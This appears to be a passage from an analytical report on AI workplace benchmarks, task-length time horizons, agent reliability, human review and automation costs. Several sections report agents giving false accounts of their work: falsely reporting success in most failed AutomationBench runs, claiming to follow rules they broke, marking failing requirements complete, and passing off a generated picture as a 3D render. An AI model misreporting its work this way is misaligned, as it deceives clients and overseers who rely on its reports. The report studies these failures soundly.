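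The rise came partly from better models and partly from changes to the test set-up. Brand and Burnham report that agents in the first round had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July they had 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also reviewed each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The testers raised the spending limit from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. Nobody has worked out how much of the rise came from each cause.

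This test comes the closest of these to measuring replacement. A client who orders a logo from a freelancer is buying a file, and if an AI supplies a file that the client likes as much, the freelancer loses the sale. The standard may be too strict, since some clients would accept a slightly worse logo at a tenth of the price. In other ways the test is easier than freelance work. The builders left out projects that involve direct contact with the client, such as tutoring, and projects whose value takes a long time to show, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also needed results that graders could see or hear, so the projects lean towards design, video and audio.

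Scale Labs reports that graders agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that the grading is reliable, because almost all the work failed, and two graders who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. Outsiders can inspect only ten of the projects. Epoch AI's benchmark review, *Remote Labor Index*, gives the verdict "Not enough info".

### An AI grader that accepted too much

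Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it. The researchers built an AI grader that opens and inspects both pieces of work, then decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. People had accepted 3.3% of the work from four earlier systems, so the researchers set the grader's strictness by adjusting a single threshold until it accepted about the same share of that work. They then used it on two newer models.

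| Model | Projects people accepted | Projects the AI grader accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 of 240) | 17.9% (43 of 240) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 of 240) | 18.8% (45 of 240) |

So at least 28 of the 43 GPT-5.5 results that the grader accepted were ones that people had rejected.

The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that the grader, like the agents it grades, is still poor at operating the software the work requires. To judge an architect's work, it has to open the files in the right program, turn the model around and look for faults. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude, misshapen 3D model. Anyone who opened the model could tell that the picture was fake, but a grader that can't use the software reliably has only the picture to judge by.

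The choice of threshold probably made the problem worse. Many failures in the index's first round were easy to spot. Of the failed projects, 45.6% had amateurish quality and 35.7% had missing or unfinished parts. A threshold that suits such work may be too lenient for a newer model whose failures are harder to spot.

The grader still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it is useful for tracking progress. But it would be a poor check on real work. If a company had relied on it to approve GPT-5.5's projects, the client would have received unacceptable work in at least 28 of 240 cases, or about 12%, which is the value of m in the replacement condition.

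OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts on 66% of comparisons, close to the 71% on which experts agreed with each other. But the 66% is an average, and a grader can reach it while consistently favouring one new model's style. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts. The 71% also shows that professionals often disagree about whose work is better.

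An AI grader is more reliable when it only has to check facts. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The agent gets a set of files, many of them from unrelated projects, and might have to work out whether the information exposed in a data breach is personal data under European law. An AI then checks the answer against a list of specific facts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score, 30%, in February 2026. Brand and Burnham point out that the task writers used language models to make the tasks harder, so the 30% isn't an estimate of how much of a junior banker's work AI could do.

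### An office that tested AI on its own work

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test run by Epoch AI, which has the advantage of knowing exactly what it would accept from an employee. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. The leading models met 65% of the marking criteria on average.

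Hong and colleagues say that, despite the 65%, Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier criteria. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that anyone could run. When Fable 5.1 designed a graphic, it crammed in too much information, even with many examples of Epoch's style to follow. Epoch's designer made a clean, simple chart from the same request.

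AI did take over part of one step, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 can now produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and partly automated it in its daily work. Someone presumably still checks the charts, because some first attempts aren't acceptable.

This is the clearest case of replacement in any of these tests, yet it adds nothing to the score. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks once AI can do them, the average will cover only the remaining work. It could stay at 65% for years while AI took over one step after another. A list of the dropped tasks, with the date each was dropped, would be more useful to an employer than the average.

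Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also failed to meet this standard in Hong's November test. This is one research organisation's standard, though, and Epoch publishes its work under its own name. A firm that needs charts for an internal meeting might accept much of the work that Epoch rejects.

### Whole processes in simulated companies

A lot of office work consists of changing records in several systems according to company rules, rather than producing a report or drawing. A program can grade this work by inspecting the records afterwards, which is the method used in *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026). Shepard and Salimans work at Zapier, whose software connects business applications, and they had AI models write tasks modelled on its customers' workflows. In one task, a video meeting clashes with a calendar event. The agent has to find the company's priority policy in a spreadsheet,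 mark the lower-priority one as rescheduled, and post a summary with both ID numbers. It succeeds only if every record is right at the end and it has done nothing it shouldn't, such as emailing the entire company.

In April 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks in AutomationBench. Newer models have probably done better, since OpenAI's announcement of a later model, *GPT-6 Astra*, features the benchmark among its main tests.

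Shepard and Salimans started with workflows that customers had complained about, then made the easy ones harder by adding irrelevant data, records with confusingly similar names, and rules that override other rules. The 9.9% therefore doesn't show that AI could do only a tenth of such work. The small model Haiku scored 1.5% on the benchmark but 97% on a separate set of simple workflows with explicit instructions, and either figure could be right for a particular office.

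Much of the difficulty lay in finding the right system and the right command. When Shepard and Salimans supplied a sheet of hints about where to look, even small models scored around 80% to 100%. A company could write such hints once for a process that it repeats thousands of times. That set-up cost might make it economical to replace the worker where doing so would otherwise be impractical.

A bigger obstacle is that the models often reported success when they had failed. Opus did so in 72% of its failed runs, which means about two thirds of all its runs ended with a false report that the work was done. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 91% of its failed runs. A supervisor therefore couldn't save time by checking only the runs where the agent reported a problem.

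*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates an entire nine-hour working day. It includes 56 companies, each with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent must handle routine requests while advancing a project that spans several departments and includes work only colleagues can complete. New tasks and events can also arrive during the day (EconoTimes, *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays*, 2026). The agent passes if it meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited.

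In results from December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 39 of the 56 days (69.6%) and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%. Fable's score is remarkably high for a test this close to a job, but on the other 17 days it left something undone or did something forbidden. Few people would get through every one of these days without a slip, so deciding whether Fable is worse than an employee would require measuring how often people pass the same days.

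### Why the scores are so far apart

The same model can score much higher on one test built from paid work than on another. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, although at different reasoning settings. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 30% on APEX-Agents and 4.2% on the Remote Labor Index.

| Test | Source of tasks | What the AI gets | Who grades | What the score counts | Best score |
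|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals, from their own past work | Everything it needs and little else | Professionals in the same occupation | Results as good as the professional's, or better | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | The brief and the necessary files | Three trained graders | Results as good as the freelancer's that a client would accept | 15.8% (July 2026) |
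| APEX-Agents | Bankers, consultants and lawyers | Many files, most of them irrelevant | An AI with a list of facts | Tasks with correct answers | 30% (February 2026) |
| Epoch's office test | Work that staff do regularly | About what a new employee gets | Epoch, by its standard for staff | Criteria met | 65% (October 2026) |
| AutomationBench | AI models, from customers' workflows | One instruction and a searchable list of commands | A program | Tasks with every record right | 9.9% (April 2026) |
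| ORGWorld | Simulated companies | A handbook, business systems and simulated colleagues | A program | Days with every duty met and nothing prohibited | 69.6% (December 2026) |

The kind of output explains a good part of the spread. Language models are good at producing documents, spreadsheets and slides, which make up most GDPval deliverables, but bad at producing the 3D models or video that many freelance projects need. The length of the work seems to matter less, since language models did no worse on freelance projects that had taken people longer.

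An agent's score can depend as much on how the tester combines the criteria as on the work itself. *HANDBOOK.md* (Chen, 2026) gave agents routine work in fields such as medical billing and insurance, with written procedures of 20 to 124 pages to follow. Each task had about 13 criteria, and an agent passed only if it met all of them. The best of 30 set-ups passed 36.2% of the time. If failures were independent, an agent that met each of 13 criteria 92% of the time would score 92% when graded on the share of criteria met, but about 34% when required to meet them all.

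This gap is even larger in software development. Xuan (2026), in *SWE-CoWork*, gave agents 101 assignments in simulated engineering organisations. The two best models wrote code that passed about 63% of its tests, but they finished fewer than 8% of the assignments. The completion rate is the relevant figure for whether agents can replace developers, while the test pass rate is relevant to how well they can assist them.

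The choice of tasks also matters. Those in AutomationBench and APEX-Agents were chosen to be hard, while OpenAI tried to cover each occupation's main activities. None of the six percentages estimates the share of people's work that AI could take over, and averaging them makes little sense.

### Asking, remembering and answering for the work

GDPval's requests contain all the information the AI needs, unlike many requests at work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that models did worse when requests contained less context. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people.

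SWE-CoWork includes some of this. The agent starts with a brief handover note, and 26 simulated colleagues hold many of the requirements missing from it. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague put off a question, agents often did not ask again.

Xuan tested whether AI agents fail because the job is poorly explained, as their defenders sometimes say, by giving two models all the requirements at the start. The models passed about 16 percentage points more tests but completed no more assignments. The agents left work unfinished even with all the requirements, and 31% of the requirements they reported as complete failed their tests. Better instructions would help, but somebody would still have to keep track of what was done.

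Employees also know things that no instruction mentions. An account manager might remember that the client turned down a similar offer last spring, and that the warehouse usually delivers a week later than it promises. *WorkWorlds* (2026) criticises earlier tests for building only the systems and data that their tasks need, without the company's history or the different information that different employees have. In APEX-Agents, for example, every task in a project draws on the same pool of files, whoever is supposed to be doing the work. An agent that starts each task with a fresh set of files cannot show whether it would pick up the kind of knowledge the account manager has.

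Simulated colleagues supply some of the missing context, but they are probably easier to deal with than real ones. According to *CoworkerBench* (2026), the simulated colleagues in ORGWorld follow scripts written in advance, and those in SWE-CoWork answer any question that gives them enough context. Real colleagues misunderstand questions, forget to reply and sometimes have reasons not to help. With real colleagues, Fable 5.2 might pass fewer than 69.6% of its days, or it might pass more because they can notice mistakes and point them out.

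Responsibility is harder to simulate. A freelancer who passes off a fake picture as a render of the client's bathroom may have to return the money, and loses the next commission. An accountant who approves false figures may have to answer to an employer, a regulator or a court. GPT-5.5's fake picture counted as one failed project out of 240, just as an honest drawing that wasn't quite good enough would have. HANDBOOK.md's stricter grading doesn't change this, although Chen found agents that carried out a required check and then acted against its result, and agents that claimed to have followed rules they had broken.

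When AI does the work, responsibility for it passes to whoever assigned it or sends it out, and that person will usually want to check the result. OpenAI's main estimate of the time and money AI saves on GDPval tasks assumes that an expert reviews each result and redoes the task if none is satisfactory. Reviewing a report that takes seven hours to write might take an hour, so most of the saving would remain. But the reviewer has to know enough to recognise a bad report, and a company that has replaced all its report writers may no longer employ anyone who does.

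## Does one success score capture task length and reliability?

A reviewer can't tell from a single success score which work is likely to be wrong, so the score doesn't help her save time by reading only that work. The errors may be concentrated in the longest tasks, or they may change from one run to the next. Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities by measuring how success changes with task length and how much it varies when an agent repeats the same task.

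### METR's time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed describing a model by the length of the tasks it can do. People with relevant expertise first attempt each task, and the average time of those who succeed becomes the task's length. The model then attempts the same tasks, and the researchers fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts its chance of success, P, from the length. One way to write the curve is

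P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve predicts 80% success.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. These two points imply that b is about 0.8. On a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, or about 23 hours, GPT-5 would therefore succeed 13% of the time. At the other end, the curve reaches 99% only for tasks that take a person about half a minute. That last figure is an extrapolation, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short,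 and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that figure. The interval is wide because the model could already do most of METR's tasks. In May, METR added a notice that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

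METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks and published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

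The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

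Increasing task length by the same factor also does not always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, an 80% horizon in this range, such as GPT-5's 25 minutes, could shift substantially after a small change in the model.

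### What an hour on METR's clock is worth at work

METR warns against reading a 40-hour horizon as a week of an employee's work. The people it times are skilled but new to the task, like a contractor on the first day. An employee who knows the company's code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. In METR's earlier research, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole.

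The November update included some tasks that need more judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both tests are narrow, but they involve work that a program can't easily mark, as does much office work.

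*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) gives figures on work that OpenAI's own researchers hand to agents. The agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026). Success also varied by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

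The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is also wider inside OpenAI than on METR's tasks. The ratios in Naam's comparison imply an internal 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. If OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of tasks that take two to four hours, requiring 80% success would cut the length of task they could handle by a factor of ten or more. These figures aren't directly comparable with METR's, since OpenAI's staff know their systems well and may delegate some tasks that nobody could complete as described. But for a company deciding what to delegate, they are a more accurate guide than a horizon of a working week.

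### Office tasks that barely get harder with length

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from Neil Thompson's group at MIT, tested whether longer office tasks are harder for AI. The researchers used GPT-4 to select O*NET tasks on which a language model could reduce the time needed by at least 10%. They collected 12,078 realistic examples of 6,648 tasks and gave each example to five of 41 language models.

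People experienced in the work then rated each response from 1 to 9 by how a hypothetical manager would judge it. A score of 7 or more meant the manager could use the response without editing it.

| Score | Meaning | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Needs editing or redoing | 40.0% |
| 7 | Usable as it is, and just good enough | 10.3% |
| 8 | Usable, and as good as an average worker's | 22.7% |
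| 9 | Usable, and better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

On average, 60% of responses were usable without edits. From that average, a tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. Length had no statistically detectable effect in roughly half of the job families, and in the others the same increase lowered success by 3.5 to 9.7 points. The kind of work mattered more, with average success ranging from 49.8% in legal occupations to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only tasks that involve text.

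Mertens and colleagues use these results to argue that AI progress is a "rising tide" rather than a "crashing wave", in which models go from failing nearly all tasks of a certain length to completing nearly all of them. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the leading models' success rate rose from about 60% to 70% on tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and by similar amounts on shorter and longer tasks. If that pace continues, success rates will reach 88% to 97% by 2030, which Mertens and colleagues regard as an upper bound.

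A time horizon isn't much use when success falls as slowly with task length as Mertens and colleagues find. On their fitted curve, the 50% time horizon is about 100 hours, but the 80% horizon is about three seconds. Doubling times can mislead for the same reason. They find that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which looks like faster progress than METR's 3.6 months. But on their curve, a doubling raises success on a given task by only about two percentage points. On METR's curve for GPT-5, a doubling would raise success on a task from 50% to 64%.

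A response that is usable without edits is close to what a company needs for replacement, but someone still has to identify which 60% of responses are usable. A gradual rise in the success rate can also cause a sudden change at one company, as in the invoice example.

### Why length matters on one test and not another

On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety found that success stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer. A skilled person can transcribe music quickly but current models can't do it, while a model may take minutes to make a piece of digital art that takes a person hours. The evidence is thin because even the best model passed only about 38 projects, which would be about eight per group if they were divided into five groups by length. Success rates were also low, which left little room for a decline.

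| | METR's tasks | *Crashing Waves* | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity | Text-based tasks from most US occupations | Freelance projects, often visual |
| Source of human times | Mostly timed attempts | Estimates by people who know the work | The freelancers who did the work |
| Who judges the result | A program | Experienced workers, imagining a manager | Trained graders, comparing it with the freelancer's work |
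| Effect of a tenfold longer task | From 50% to about 13% (GPT-5) | About 6.6 points lower | None, or slightly higher success |

The structure of the tasks probably explains much of the difference. METR excludes work that people could easily split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another fault and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. But a report on ten branch offices may take ten times as long as one on a single office because it has ten sections, and a mistake about one office needn't affect the others. Mertens and colleagues show that the slope of their curve could reflect the number of steps that depend on earlier ones, though their results don't rely on that interpretation.

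How the tasks were selected may also matter. Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks where GPT-4 predicted that a language model would help, which removed many that models would fail regardless of length. METR needs tasks that a program can mark. This favours work with an exact right answer, where one wrong line can mean failure.

Graders could also flatten the curve by missing more errors in longer responses, which would make long tasks look easier than they are. A test suite checks the end of a long program as strictly as the beginning, but a person reading a long response may miss an error on the last page. Researchers could test this by planting errors in responses of different lengths and counting how many the graders catch.

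The human times are also less precise in *Crashing Waves*, because workers estimated them. Random errors in these estimates would make the effect of length look smaller, but they can't account for all of the difference. Errors would have to make up about six sevenths of the variation in recorded times to flatten a slope like GPT-5's to the one Mertens and colleagues found. Mixing many models together isn't the main reason either, because the curve stayed flat when the researchers allowed for differences between models.

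A time horizon is therefore a reasonable guide to how well a model will do on a long programming job, but a poor guide for a long report. For both, a company still needs a trial on its own cases. If the work in a step varies in length, the company should report results for short and long cases separately.

### When an agent repeats the same task

A company that hands a step to an agent will run it thousands of times, so it also needs to know how much the results vary. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on each run, and one run doesn't affect the next. Over five runs, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@5) is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%, but the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

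pass@5 is the better guide when something can pick out the successful attempt at little cost. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can ask for five and keep the one that passes. pass^5 suits a service that receives the same request again and again, such as a bank whose customers all ask how to replace a lost card. A company with 10,000 different invoices falls between these cases, because it processes each invoice only once. The average success rate is enough to estimate how many errors it will have, but not to find them.

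It matters whether an agent fails the same tasks each time, as Narayanan's comparison of two agents with 70% accuracy illustrates. Suppose three agents each succeed in half their runs. The first always solves the same half of the tasks and never the other half. The second has an even chance on every task. The last always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and has an even chance on the rest. GPT-5 was much like this last agent in METR's tests on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours.

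Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a formula that distinguishes between such agents. If p is an agent's success rate on one task over repeated runs, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

On a given task, an agent that always succeeds has a success rate of p = 1 and a consistency score of 1. An agent that always fails has p = 0 and also scores 1, because it is just as predictable. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent's overall consistency is the average of its scores across tasks.

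| Agent | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same half | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Even chance on every task | 50% | 97% | 3% | 0 |
| Like GPT-5 | 50% | 66% | 34% | 0.67 |

A high consistency score isn't good news by itself, though, since an agent that fails every task also scores 1.

### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University borrow their approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have to show how a system fails as well as how often. They divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures.

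Consistency covers whether an agent gets the same result each time, takes similar actions and uses similar amounts of time and money. To measure robustness, the researchers introduce a change that shouldn't matter, such as a reworded request, a different date format or a temporary fault in a tool, and divide the agent's accuracy after the change by its accuracy under normal conditions. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.

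Predictability concerns whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. An agent that is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 10% it gets wrong. The researchers therefore also measure how often an agent is more confident in a success than in a failure.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule and the average severity of those violations. An agent that did the worst possible damage in 1% of its tasks would score 0.99. Because rare, severe harm barely lowers the score, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a limit that an agent must meet. The invoice example needed a ceiling on missed errors for much the same reason.

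One study tested 15 models on two benchmarks, running each task five times. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, and the leading developers' models had similar reliability scores. But calibration improved noticeably, and newer models broke fewer rules. Both gains help a company that wants to replace a workflow step, because better calibration makes errors easier to find and fewer violations reduce the risk of expensive errors.

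The small overall gain may partly result from how consistency is measured. Suppose a new model solves a task half the time, and its predecessor never solved it. Consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, even though the model has only become more useful. This will often happen as models gain new abilities, and it doesn't mean they are getting worse at what they could already do. The pass^5 measure avoids this problem because it would rise from 0 to 3% in this example.

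Five runs per task is also a small number. If an agent has an even chance of success on a task, its consistency should be 0, but five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all go the same way. The formula therefore gives 0.2 on average, which makes erratic agents look steadier than they are. Measuring whether an agent takes the same route each time may suit an auditor who wants every case handled the same way, but in creative work a different route can be just as good. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving that measure out for such work.

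Two benchmarks can't represent the variety of work in a company, and the study deliberately leaves out attacks by people trying to trick the agent. It also uses a language model to check whether an agent has broken a rule, and this check could miss the violations that take the most expertise to spot.

### Will better models become reliable anyway?

Some evidence suggests that reliability might not need separate attention if models keep improving. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and expects the same of horizons at higher success rates.

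Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is independent of capability, because a very capable system can be unreliable and a weaker one can be reliable at the few things it does. The three agents above show that this is true at middling accuracy, but it can't be true when accuracy is close to 100%, because too few failures remain for an agent's results to vary much. An agent with 90% accuracy must have a consistency of at least 0.64, and one with 99% accuracy at least 0.96.

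On GPT-5's curve, the model succeeds at a 25-minute task 80% of the time. If the curve keeps its shape while the horizon doubles, success on that task reaches 99% after nearly six doublings and 99.9% after nearly ten. At one doubling every 3.6 months, reaching 99% would take about 20 months and reaching 99.9% about three years. At the older rate of one every seven months, reaching 99% would take more than three years and reaching 99.9% nearly six.

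Those estimates are probably too optimistic for work outside METR's tasks. Rare failures can have different causes from common ones. For example, an agent can fail by correctly following the outdated invoice procedure, and a more capable model won't necessarily notice that the procedure is outdated. The remaining failures may also be severe even if the failure rate falls. A company could reasonably expect new models to need less checking, but it would still have to measure how much checking the current one needs.

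### How much review does an agent need?

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents READY, a method for calculating the cheapest way to combine an agent with human review while meeting a chosen standard of reliability. Chatrath and colleagues point out that pass^k measures consistency but ignores human oversight and its cost.

READY has three stages. The company first defines a successful case, which may require proper evidence and procedure as well as the right answer, and runs the agent on representative cases. It then compares review policies, such as sending a person every result below a set confidence level. For each policy, it estimates the reliability of the final results and the total cost of the agent and reviewers, and it picks the cheapest policy that meets the reliability target. The company can also set a limit on serious losses.

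In the last stage, the company fixes that policy and tests it on new cases, because a policy chosen from many candidates may have looked good partly by luck. The agent qualifies only if the new results show, with enough statistical confidence, that the policy meets the target. READY also reports when no policy reaches the target.

Two equally accurate agents can need different amounts of review. Suppose each handles 1,000 cases and gets 800 right, the company using them wants at least 950 correct results, and reviewers correct every error they see. The first agent is unsure about 250 cases, which include 160 of its 200 errors. Reviewing those cases leaves 40 errors, so the company meets its target by reviewing a quarter of the work. The second agent is equally confident about every case, so the company has to choose cases at random and must review 750 of them to reduce the number of errors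 to 50.

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In one kind of audit, the agent has to decide whether an intensive care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It must find the patient's earlier creatinine levels (a measure of kidney function), check the levels after the scan, rule out long-term dialysis and apply the clinical standard. It then answers yes or no, or reports that the data are missing or medically ambiguous, and states its confidence.

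GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, so their accuracy was nearly equal. But to qualify at a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5. Over 1,000 audits, clinicians would have to read 96 more cases with GPT-5.4, which would take 32 hours at 20 minutes per case.

These review shares are surprisingly high. If clinicians corrected every error, sending them a random 12% of GPT-5.4's audits would be enough to raise accuracy from 72.8% to 76%. The much larger share that READY requires must therefore allow for something else, probably reviewers' own mistakes or statistical uncertainty. The 76% target is also low, because a system that meets it may still be wrong in almost a quarter of cases, which few hospitals would accept. A stricter target could change which agent needs less review.

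Even so, READY provides much of the information that the replacement condition requires and that an accuracy score omits. It estimates the cost of the reviewers' work and the errors that remain after their review. As with EnterpriseVal, the results apply only to the exact system tested, and a hospital with different patients would have to repeat the evaluation.

Clinical audits are a convenient place to start because the agent finishes its work before anyone reviews it, so researchers can save its results once and use them to compare many review policies. When a person can step in partway through a task, the intervention changes what the agent does next, so the company would have to run or simulate each policy separately.

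## How far cost limits replacement

A hospital that buys a finished agent mainly has to consider the cost of review, but an organisation that has to build or adapt a system may find that the engineering costs more than the work is worth. Researchers at MIT estimated how often this happens in computer vision (software that recognises what is in an image), where they had better cost data than for language models.

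### A camera system for five bakers

The bakery example in the group's Brookings article comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024). In that example, a camera system that checks ingredients can save a small bakery at most 6% of its five bakers' pay, or $14,400 a year.

The study assumes the system costs $1,765,000 to build and install and $242,840 a year to maintain. Over a five-year life, with future money discounted at 5% a year, the engineering would cost about $2.9 million and the small bakery would save about $65,000. A bakery would need around 220 bakers for the savings to cover the engineering alone. Computing would add little, at most about $240 a year for the small bakery on the study's assumptions.

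The engineering figure has a weak basis because it comes from a single case study of a forecasting project, not a vision system, and the researchers applied it to every task. They also considered a bare-bones version in which data and computing are free and a small team costs $165,000 at the start and $122,840 a year after that. In that version, about 55 bakers would be enough.

### How the study reached 23%

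To extend this from one bakery to the US economy, the researchers searched O*NET by hand and found 414 tasks in non-farm businesses that a vision system might do. They asked people who knew each job how accurate the work had to be and what it would cost to collect one more training example. They used a formula from earlier experiments to calculate how much training data a system of that accuracy would need, and so what it would cost. They also estimated how many people do each task in firms of different sizes. They counted a task as worth automating at a firm if the system would cost less over five years than the workers' time.

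Vision tasks made up 1.6% of pay in these businesses, and the vision tasks worth automating made up about 0.4%. Using unrounded figures, that is 23% of the pay for vision tasks. Most of that 23% is in very large firms. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, bigger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

The result is fairly stable when one assumption changes at a time. Cheaper engineering, cheaper data or a lower accuracy requirement raised the share to 33% at most, and the bare-bones version raised it to 49%. If a system were worth twice as much as the worker it replaced, the share would be 30%. Two weaknesses are harder to test. First, about 40% of the tasks need more than 95% accuracy, and the cost formula has no data above that level. Second, Svanberg and colleagues compared their scores with unemployment risk by occupation from 2010 to 2020.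 A combination of exposure and cost explained 10.9% of the variation, compared with 10.7% for the best older measure, which ignored cost. Few firms used such systems in that decade, so this isn't a strong test, but it gives little sign that adding cost improves the prediction.

### Buying only part of the accuracy

The 2024 study covered only systems good enough to replace the worker at a task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) lets the firm choose how accurate a system to pay for, with people doing whatever the system can't.

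Extra accuracy gets steadily more expensive. The researchers trained an image-recognition model under 80 combinations of task difficulty, data and model size, and used the results to estimate how much human time each level of investment saves. For a task with two possible answers, such as whether a part is defective, a small system saves 80% of the human time. Using four times as much data, five times as much training and a model 20 times as large raises that to only 91%. For a task with 500 possible answers, the same increase raises the saving from 35% to 75%.

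To convert accuracy into time, they use entropy, a measure of uncertainty that one can count in yes-or-no questions. Suppose a worker sorts parts into eight equally common types. Three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the type, because each halves the possibilities. If the AI narrows the choice to two types, one question remains, and the AI has saved two thirds of the work. The general formula is

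share of time saved = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_required)

H_task is the uncertainty at the start, H_AI is the uncertainty left after the AI has examined the task, and H_required is the uncertainty left after an ordinary worker has finished, which need not be zero because workers make mistakes too. When the AI leaves no more uncertainty than the worker would, the share is 1 and the firm can automate fully. The firm then compares the wages it would save with the cost of the system and chooses no, partial or full automation.

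Psychology experiments support the link between entropy and time, because people's reaction times rise in step with the entropy of a choice. The link is reasonable for sorting parts but doubtful for reading a scan. A radiologist with a shortlist of two diagnoses still has to look at the whole image, and has to start again if neither is right. The formula therefore probably overstates what partial automation saves on difficult work.

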